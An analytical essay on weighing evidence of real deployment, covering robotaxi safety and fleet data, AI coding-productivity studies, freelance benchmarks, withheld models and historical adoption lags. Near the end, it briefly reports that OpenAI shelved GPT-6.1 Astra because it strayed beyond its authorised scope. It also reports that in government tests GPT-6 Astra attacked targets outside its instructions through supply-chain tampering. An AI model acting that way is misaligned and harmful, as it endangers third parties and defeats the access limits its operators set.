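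However, some of the overall gap arises because Waymos drive empty between rides, while a car with a human driver always has at least one person inside who could be hurt. This lowers Waymo's injury rate per mile even if its cars crash just as often. It can't explain the result for pedestrians, since they are outside the car. Human drivers also fail to report some injury crashes to the police, so a benchmark that doesn't estimate the missing crashes makes human drivers look safer than they are.

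Deaths remain too rare for a useful comparison. Waymo has driven nearly 275 million miles, the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths. Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit several stopped vehicles.

Insurance claims offer a partly independent check, because claimants have a financial reason to report harm. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), Di Lillo and colleagues compared Waymo's liability claims with a benchmark from the reinsurer Swiss Re, which covered more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 9 claims for property damage and 2 for bodily injury. At the benchmark rates, human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance, so Waymo's claims were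 88% and 92% lower. Compared with only recent car models, they were 86% and 90% lower.

Two injury claims is a small count, but even the upper end of its 95% interval, about 7, would be 72% below the benchmark. The bigger weakness is that Waymo staff also worked on this study. Together, the studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile on city streets. They are much less reassuring about freeways, and injury rates did not predict the construction-zone incidents in November, because nobody had been hurt.

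### Tesla in Texas

Tesla began robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors aboard (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On 1 January 2026 Brooks wrote that the company had "a facade of being operational", which was a fair description because every car had an employee in it. Tesla gave its first rides without monitors later that month, but only a handful of cars were running without them that spring.

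By August, Tesla's Austin fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously, according to Bonk (2026) in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. All 170 rides that trackers recorded there were unsupervised. The rides weren't a random sample, because enthusiasts chose when and where to ride. If they had been, the rule of three would put the share of monitored rides below about 2%. Even so, chance could not explain the result if half the cars had monitors.

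Tesla launched the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, at an event in Austin on 3 September and opened it to the public shortly afterwards. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) dates the first Cybercab rides in Dallas, the second city, to 19 November.

| Date in 2026 | Tesla's claim | Texas register | Riders' logs |
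|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | | 42 vehicles | |
| 22 July | 380,000 miles without monitors | | |
| August | | | All 170 tracked rides in Austin unsupervised |
| 3 September | Over 1 million miles without monitors | | |
| 9 October | Over 300 Cybercabs (October) | 319 Cybercabs and 420 Model Ys | |
| 18 October | 3.11 million miles without monitors | | |
| 25 November | | 822 Cybercabs and 734 Model Ys | |
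| 26 November | | 1,107 Cybercabs | 518 Cybercabs seen |

The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles keeps the register, which is public. Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026) gives the count for May, and Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* gives the counts for 9 October and 25 November. Tesla Mag writes its articles with the help of AI tools, but its numbers for 18 November match those Teslarati published separately. The last row comes from Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026).

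The register supports Tesla's claim to have more than 300 Cybercabs, but there is disagreement over how many carry passengers. By late November, riders had logged 47% of the registered Cybercabs. Some of the rest had certainly given rides that nobody logged, and the state had listed 285 of them only a day or so before the count. Others may have been waiting for a launch. Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) describes a video of more than 50 Cybercabs parked in rows in Dallas before rides began there.

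Registration counts overstate the size of Waymo's service as well. Waymo had 1,321 vehicles on the Texas register on 17 November, but Bloomberg's breakdown for September shows only about 500 in the state's four markets. Even allowing for growth in between, much of the difference must be cars in testing, in reserve or out of use. When Tesla passed Waymo on the register in November, it had more cars with permission to drive but did not necessarily give more rides.

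Mileage makes the difference between the companies clearer. Tesla's cars drove at most 2.1 million miles without monitors between 3 September and 18 October, or 47,000 a day. Even if all those miles were in Texas, that is about 63 a day for each of the 739 vehicles on the list on 9 October. Waymo's cars averaged about 190 miles a day each, based on its February figures. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would cover Tesla's entire total of 3.11 million miles in less than six days.

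In July, Tesla announced "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*), which an outsider can't check without knowing what counts as notable. Its first safety report, in October, made a more specific claim of no injuries and no airbag deployments in 3.11 million miles. The headline of a Russian news article, *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026), presented this as 5 million kilometres "without a single accident", although the article's text refers only to accidents with injuries.

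AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* counts 43 crash reports on Tesla's robotaxis in NHTSA's file for automated driving, up from 22 in July. Most of the crashes were trivial, and the median speed beforehand was 1 mile per hour. In one, a Cybercab carrying a passenger crossed a pavement and dropped off the kerb. Tesla's report and NHTSA's file are consistent on injuries, because only NHTSA's file includes miles driven with a safety monitor. Four more Cybercab crashes, two of them with minor injuries, happened with test drivers at the wheel, so they appear in another file and count in neither total.

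Whether zero injuries is impressive depends on how many human drivers would have caused over the same distance. Tesla estimates 9, in which case a car as safe as a human driver would have had about one chance in 8,000 of causing none. At the national rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only 2.4, and the chance rises to about 9%. City streets are more dangerous per mile than the national average, so the true number is probably closer to Tesla's estimate. But Tesla's robotaxis also stay off highways and mostly drive slowly, which is easier than ordinary driving.

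*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a critic's newsletter, draws the opposite conclusion from the same federal data, that robotaxi crashes grew faster than miles. This seems to conflict with the growth in miles driven without monitors, which rose about eightfold between July and October while crash reports doubled. But the crashes include those during monitored driving, so neither comparison is sound unless the miles include monitored driving too. Motorhead's point about five interventions by remote operators is harder to dismiss, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many staff watch the cars.

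On this evidence, Tesla's service in Austin moved from pilot to operational deployment during the summer of 2026. Anyone can book a ride, no employee sits in the car, and the service continues by default. The main doubt is whether remote staff watch each car individually. Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area still needed monitors in September and had not become an operational deployment. Brooks also predicted that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service", which now looks wrong, at least in Texas.

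### Cruise, a deployment that ended

Cruise, owned by General Motors (GM), would have passed nearly every test above. Brooks credits it with the first regular robotaxi service in the centre of a major American city, with an app that anyone could download. On 10 August 2023 California's regulator allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides all over San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state asked the company to halve its fleet.

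On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and officials said Cruise had not shown them the footage of the dragging. GM halted operations across the country and closed the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

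A forecaster who said in September 2023 that Cruise was operating would have been right. Predicting that it would still be operating two years later required different evidence, about whether regulators trusted the company and whether its owner would keep funding it. The order to halve its fleet was a better warning than its permits, which turned out to be a poor guide to both questions. Cruise won its widest permission less than eleven weeks before California suspended its driverless permits.

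Waymo and Tesla also depend on rich parent companies and on regulators who can act within a day. Waymo's far larger safety record makes a similar end less likely, but its freeway ban came just as suddenly.

### Apollo Go's missing city

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, has survived a failure that stopped its largest operation for months. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of its cars stalled in Wuhan, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The city halted the service, and China stopped issuing new permits to any robotaxi company.

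Apollo Go's robotaxis in Wuhan probably stopped because they lost their connection to the company's cloud computers. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days later, reports that the cars stopped where they were, some on major ring roads. One passenger spent almost two hours on an elevated road because neither the emergency button nor the phone on the car's screen brought help. Police reported no injuries. A draft national standard would require cars to handle a lost connection by themselves.

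China resumed permits in July (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026). In August riders could again book cars in some outer districts of Wuhan, but only by trying to get a ride could they discover whether a car would come. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) found that riders in one district completed trips, while in another the app accepted orders but no car came.

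A reader of Baidu's totals might have missed the episode. Baidu (2026) reports that Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October and had driven more than 390 million kilometres. Neither number can easily fall, because the distance is cumulative and the list of cities includes places such as London, where the cars are only being tested. The distance also includes trips with someone in charge aboard. At the second-quarter count, about 240 million of the 350 million kilometres had been driven with nobody in charge aboard.

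Baidu announced 3.1 million fully driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025. Its release a year later gave no total, only growth of about 170% in Shenzhen from the previous quarter. When a company stops publishing a number it used to advertise, the most likely reason is that the number got worse. Apollo Go still drove 34 million kilometres (about 21 million miles) that quarter, which shows that it is a large working service, though with less than half of Waymo's mileage.

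In November Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). This may be true, but establishing it would require comparing Apollo Go's crash counts with a matched human benchmark. Those counts would also leave out the Wuhan failure, which hurt nobody.

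### A table for other services

The same ranking works for delivery robots, humanoids and AI software, but the legally required filings are often missing, so a forecaster often has to start from the second row.

| Signal | What it establishes | How companies game it or readers misread it | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings required by law | Activity, crashes or vehicles under a fixed definition | Redactions, long delays, and definitions that differ between regulators; a registered vehicle may be idle | Regulators' websites, public vehicle registers, stock-exchange filings |
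| Independent counts | That outsiders can find and use the service | Enthusiasts go where service is best; unlogged units look absent | Rider trackers, journalists' test trips, customer forums |
| Safety and insurance data | How often the service causes harm, compared with people | An easy benchmark, easier roads, empty vehicles; no sign of dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet | Peer-reviewed journals, insurers' studies, crash databases |
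| Paid use over time | That customers keep coming back | Discounts, peak weeks presented as typical, publication only when use is rising | Regulators' ride counts, company accounts, repeat orders |
| Permits | That officials allow the service under stated conditions | Readers treat permission as use; officials can withdraw it overnight | Transport and safety agencies |
| Company statements | What the company is willing to claim in public | Cumulative totals that can't fall, undefined words such as "notable", measures that quietly disappear | Press releases, earnings calls, company blogs |
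| Announced plans | What the company hopes to do, or wants investors to expect | Readers count planned cities and units as real ones | Launch events, interviews; compare with the company's past dates |

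## AI software: test scores, useful work and models held back

Availability is a much weaker sign of progress for AI software than for robots. A software company can give millions of people a new model in a day, while a robotaxi company has to build cars, win permits and hire cleaners before it can serve a new city. Whether people get useful work out of a model matters more, but no public register counts that. Test scores often overstate how useful a model is. The products on sale can understate what AI can do, because a laboratory's best model may not be among them.

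### Developers who only felt faster

Programming offers the best evidence, because developers took up AI tools early and their systems log every change they make. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR with 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI use on each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

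Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. They had actually taken 19% longer with AI, according to their own records for each task (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

The slowdown applies to developers using early-2025 tools on projects that averaged over a million lines of code and that they already knew very well. Only 44% of these developers had used Cursor before. The more lasting finding is the gap between how fast the developers believed they were and the times they recorded, because many claims about AI and productivity still come from asking people how much faster they feel.

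In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and that new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR calls the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse.

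The missing tasks could hide a large saving. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours without it and two hours with it. AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks from the trial to avoid doing them without AI, the trial finds no saving. METR therefore thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it can't say by how much.

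Surveys give much higher figures. When METR (2026) asked people in the spring how AI had changed their work, the median answers were a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in its value and a threefold gain in speed. Respondents also estimated a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. They were not the trial's participants and were answering a different question, so both results could be right. But METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

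### Passing the tests and passing review

SWE-bench Verified is a widely quoted test of AI programming, made from 500 real problems in open-source projects. A model writes a fix, and an automated grader checks whether the program then behaves correctly. In a real project, the fix would go into a pull request, a set of proposed changes that another developer reviews before merging it into the main code.

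METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which code changes to accept for three of the projects, to review 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years ago, and approved only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

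Some of the rejected fixes were only untidy or ignored the project's standards. Others broke something else, or didn't solve the problem despite passing the tests. A score of 60% therefore did not mean a model could resolve 60% of real problems unaided. But the experiment doesn't establish a limit on what the models could do. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor normally would, and a round of feedback might have made many of the fixes acceptable. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

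### Where the extra output goes

Merged code still isn't a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that do whole tasks alone.

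| Output | After adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks from 180% for commits to 30% for releases. Some of the extra code adds little, since AI can use more lines to do the same job. The rest still depends on work that people do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release.

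Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of output from the stage before and fresh human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that a large increase in one input makes up for very little of the other. If the two inputs have equal weight, an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple, the output of a stage is

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *X* is the output of the previous stage, *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. Doubling *X* alone raises *Y* by 21%, and an unlimited supply of *X* raises it by only 26%. Doubling human effort as well would double the output. With several such stages in a row, even an enormous increase in code could leave only a modest increase in releases.

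Useful output may have grown by more than 30%, because a release can contain more than it used to. The table implies about 2.2 times as many commits per release. Data from four online stores for apps and other software provide a partial check. The number of new apps rose, sharply in Apple's store and in Google's store for browser extensions, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where better tools could be valuable without outsiders noticing.

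### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of a single business, covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools and didn't limit their use. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

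That figure also includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. When He and colleagues compared developers only with coworkers in the same months, the gain at April's level of use fell to a factor of 1.46, their preferred estimate. Two other methods gave average gains over the whole period of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows as people use the tools more. The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

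AI adoption raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which experienced people worked on large, mature projects, and suggests that a demonstration on a new project will overstate how much a programming tool helps on older ones.

Code review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical human reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra load by approving changes without comment.

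Developers undid merged changes no more often than before, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But this measure misses security holes and code that will be hard to maintain, and nobody measured the value of the added features. Other evidence suggests that AI-written code takes more work after the first draft. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human code. In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) found that developers later rewrote more of agents' code than of human code.

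In April 2026, the company spent only about $19 per pull request on Claude Code, its main programming agent, even after spending had risen more than tenfold in nine months. An engineer's time costs far more, so a tool that made review faster might now be worth more to this company than one that wrote code faster.

### Freelance work, judged by the client's standard

Computers can test much of a programmer's output automatically, but they can't easily judge an advertisement or an architect's drawing. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) therefore built a test from paid freelance work, the *Remote Labor Index*. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it contains 240 projects from professionals on the freelance website Upwork. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human experts compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client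 would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work acceptable.

The best success rate was 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (8.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (6.3%). The two leading rates match 6 and 38 successes out of 240 projects. A simple 95% interval for the newer rate is 12% to 21%, so the improvement is real, although most projects still fail.

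Some of the gain came from a better set-up. The original agents could spend $30 on each project, while Fable 5 could spend $150 and had a second AI agent to criticise its drafts. If every attempt had used the full $150, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average human price of $633. Most attempts stayed under the limit, so the true cost was lower. But a client would also have to pay somebody to separate the 38 acceptable results from the 202 unacceptable ones.

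The Center for AI Safety also tried to automate that checking. Its AI judge would have accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file. The AI judge ranked the models in the right order, so it could be used to compare them, but it accepted too many projects to be used to estimate how much work they can do.

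A higher rate wouldn't mean that AI could replace freelancers altogether, because the projects leave out work that requires talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) also point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for Epoch AI, that such tests use well-defined, self-contained tasks. The rate can also understate how useful AI is, since a designer might save hours by correcting an AI-generated floor plan that a client would have rejected.

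Newer models score much higher on other tests of professional work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists a top pass rate of 45.9% on 122 tasks, with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, at 42.6%. Those tasks have easily verified outcomes, so the difference from 15.8% reflects the choice of tasks as well as progress since July.

### Models that the public cannot use

All these studies measure models that outsiders could try. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also described capabilities that most customers could not buy.

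OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It had just classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety rules (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI reports on its launch page that, without the product's safeguards, Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks and 42.4% on a second such test. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% and 30.3%. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full functions (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Anyone who judged Astra by the public version would greatly underestimate its hacking ability.

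Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal article in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A customer who gives an agent access to one database needs to know that it will leave the others alone. The model may well have been more capable than Astra, but it failed an important test and remained a prototype.

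On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by another unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Outsiders can examine the capability without access to the model, but they still don't know how many problems it failed, what the attempts cost or how much people helped. Those gaps matter less in mathematics than in housework, because a theorem needs to be proved only once. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), from The Next Web, reports OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

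The laboratories also use their models internally. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported and measures authorship more than productivity. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by the end, yet their preferred estimate of the gain in output was 46%. If people had still been writing as much code as before, a 90% share would have implied a tenfold increase.

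Anthropic also reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, perhaps heavily. At OpenAI, people had to intervene in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its research agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26% figure. An AI judge overrated freelance projects two- to threefold, so a check by people outside the company would be valuable. The rise is probably too large to be only a rating error, but the 26% itself is uncertain.

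### Does a missing product mean a missing capability?

Sceptics often reason from the absence of a product. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A laboratory that has a capability can make a product from it.
2. The laboratory would want to sell the product.
3. Nothing outside its control would prevent the sale.
4. Outsiders would notice the product.
5. They have noticed none, so no laboratory has the capability.

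The first premise is false when a model is too unreliable or too expensive. GPT-6.1 Astra was too unreliable in October. A model would be too expensive if it cost $10,000 to solve a problem and customers would pay only $100 for the solution.

The second fails when a company expects to lose more than it would earn. It may fear that criminals will use the product, as with Astra's cyber functions, or prefer to keep a good research tool away from competitors. OpenAI published the mathematics its model produced but not the model. Whatever the company's reason, this let it show the model's ability without giving rivals anything to test.

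Legal restrictions or a shortage of computing power can make the third premise false. According to The Decoder, evaluators had scored 218 of Fable 5's 240 freelance projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A chip shortage can also limit access. If a new model needs ten times as much computing power per answer as the old one, the same chips can serve only a tenth as many requests, and the company may keep the model for its own staff or a few rich customers.

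The fourth premise fails for products with few users, such as a security tool offered only to selected testers or a program a bank builds for itself. Demirer and colleagues could not have seen either in their data.

The absence of a product is evidence against a capability, but its strength depends on how likely a product would be if the capability existed. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that some laboratory has a capability. If the capability would have had a 90% chance of leading to a visible product by now, finding none lowers the forecaster's estimate to 9%. If that chance is 30%, the estimate falls only to 41%.

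Millions of firms would want an AI bookkeeper that never needed checking, few people would consider it dangerous, and many companies could compete to sell it. If none is on sale two years after somebody announces the capability, the announcement was probably wrong. For an AI that can break into well-defended computers, the lack of a product is weak evidence against the capability, because the developer might hold the model back as too dangerous to sell.

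Forecasters can misuse these exceptions to defend failed predictions. If someone predicted dependable AI bookkeepers for 2026 and none appeared, they could claim that a laboratory had built one and kept it secret. They could repeat that excuse every year, so nobody could ever prove the forecast wrong. Anyone who claims a hidden capability should name the task and the model, and provide evidence that other people can examine.

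| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System card, a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards | Scores on named tests, sometimes with safeguards off | The developer chooses the tests and usually publishes only at release |
| Outside evaluators | That people who don't sell the model have seen it do the task | The developer controls their access, and may limit what they publish |
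| Published outputs | That the work is correct, if others can check it | Failed attempts, costs and human help stay hidden |
| Later release | Whether the claimed ability was there | It may come years later, or with the relevant functions blocked |

Astra's cyber ability passes the second of these checks. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that in 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra attacked targets outside its instructions by tampering with software those targets relied on, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The result supports OpenAI's claim that the model has powerful hacking skills, and is a good reason not to sell them to everyone.

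No comparable evidence exists for a secret model that can do most office work. A laboratory that had one could produce such evidence without releasing the model. Scale Labs keeps 230 of its freelance projects private, and developers can ask it to evaluate their models. If a secret model completed 150 of those projects to a client's standard, sceptics would have to take it seriously even if nobody could buy it.

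## How long the step from demonstration to use has taken

A laboratory that proved it had such a model would still have to turn it into something people use. The lag between a first convincing demonstration and operational deployment or wide adoption has ranged from one year to more than forty in well-documented cases. This range partly reflects differences between technologies and partly depends on which events one picks as the start and end.

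### Self-driving taxis

In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a modified minivan that steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles (Carnegie Mellon University, 2015). The computer only steered, using video images to find the road, while the researchers worked the throttle and brake, according to the university's *Navlab 5*. At about the same time, a German car made a comparable trip to Denmark, covering more than 1,050 miles at up to 111 miles per hour, according to Roos's history of the field.

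The starting date is later if the demonstration must show a machine controlling the whole vehicle. In March 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best entry covered about 7 miles of a roughly 140-mile course. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. In November 2007 six finished a course through a mock town with moving traffic.

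Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the general public on 8 October 2020. In its announcement (Waymo, 2020), the company looked back only five years, to what it calls the world's first ride in a self-driving car, taken by a blind man named Steve Mahan.

The end date is debatable too. Waymo launched its taxi app in late 2018, but every car had a safety driver, according to New Atlas. In a pilot starting in the summer of 2019, a few hundred selected riders who had signed non-disclosure agreements travelled without one (Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020)). In the public service of 2020, nobody controlled the cars from inside or remotely (Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020)), but the service covered only about 50 square miles, according to Carscoops.

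The lag for robotaxis depends more on the start date chosen, which can change it by twenty years (1995 or 2015), than on the end date, which changes it by two (2018 or 2020). The fairest start is probably 2007, when vehicles did all the driving and had to cope with traffic. Counting from then to 2020 gives a lag of 13 years.

### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and the organisers had picked sentences it could handle. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, suggested that machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years.

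The American government funded machine translation research for a decade, then asked a committee of experts, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to assess the results. ALPAC reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much, and government funding then fell steeply.

Some developers continued with narrower aims. The US Air Force began using a program called Systran on Russian texts in 1970. From 1977 a Canadian program translated weather bulletins, which use a small vocabulary and repeat the same phrases. In December 1997 the search engine AltaVista put Systran on the web as a free service called Babel Fish.

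The lag was therefore 16 years to use by the Air Force and almost 44 to use by the public. Babel Fish still made many mistakes of the kind ALPAC had complained about. Its users accepted them because they wanted the gist of a web page and would never have hired a translator. The lag therefore ended partly because the new users needed less than ALPAC had demanded.

### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. This was a forecast rather than a demonstration, but its deadline makes it possible to check.

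Deep-learning products for medical imaging arrived quickly. In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared an early one, a program that outlines the chambers of the heart in scans. By mid-2025 the agency's list of AI devices included more than 900 for radiology.

Prospect reported in June 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his prediction. Hinton has since withdrawn it. One hospital could have grown for its own reasons, but Narayanan also points to projections that the profession will grow for decades. He doubts that radiologists remain in demand because of any particular skill at which they beat AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

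### Chatbots and coding assistants

OpenAI opened GPT-3, a language model, to selected developers in June 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022, about two and a half years later. The interval is 56 years if measured from Eliza, a simple chatbot from 1966.

GitHub previewed Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, in June 2021 and put it on general sale a year later. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a 2024 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, in which 62% of respondents used AI to help them code three years after the preview.

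| Technology | Start event | End event | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving taxi | Van steers itself across the US, July 1995 | Driverless rides for the public in Phoenix, October 2020 | 25 years |
| Self-driving taxi | Five vehicles finish a desert course, October 2005 | Driverless rides for the public in Phoenix, October 2020 | 15 years |
| Self-driving taxi | Six vehicles finish a course with traffic, November 2007 | Driverless rides for the public in Phoenix, October 2020 | 13 years |
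| Self-driving taxi | Steve Mahan's ride, October 2015 | Driverless rides for the public in Phoenix, October 2020 | 5 years |
| Machine translation | Georgetown–IBM showing, January 1954 | US Air Force uses Systran, 1970 | 16 years |
| Machine translation | Georgetown–IBM showing, January 1954 | Free translation on the web, December 1997 | 44 years |
| AI in radiology | Hinton's forecast, 2016 | Early deep-learning product cleared, January 2017 | Months |
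| AI in radiology | Hinton's forecast, 2016 | Hospitals stop needing new radiologists | Not reached after ten years |
| Chatbot | Developers get GPT-3, June 2020 | Public gets ChatGPT, November 2022 | 2.4 years |
| Coding assistant | Copilot preview, June 2021 | Copilot on general sale, June 2022 | 1 year |
| Coding assistant | Copilot preview, June 2021 | Most programmers in a large survey use AI, 2024 | 3 years |

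### Why some lags are so much longer

The harm an error can do explains much of the difference. A programmer can run a suggested line of code, see it fail and delete it, so an assistant that is often wrong can still be worth paying for, but nobody would ride in a driverless taxi that was wrong as often. The same contrast exists within medicine. In an American Medical Association survey discussed in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, most doctors used AI, but often for jobs such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

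Hardware adds years because companies have to build it, and because an owner who has just paid for a machine wants to wear it out before replacing it.

Software spreads fastest when it can use a delivery channel that people already have. The Air Force had been using Systran for 27 years before the web let most people try it. ChatGPT needed only a browser, and Copilot appeared inside the editor that programmers already used.

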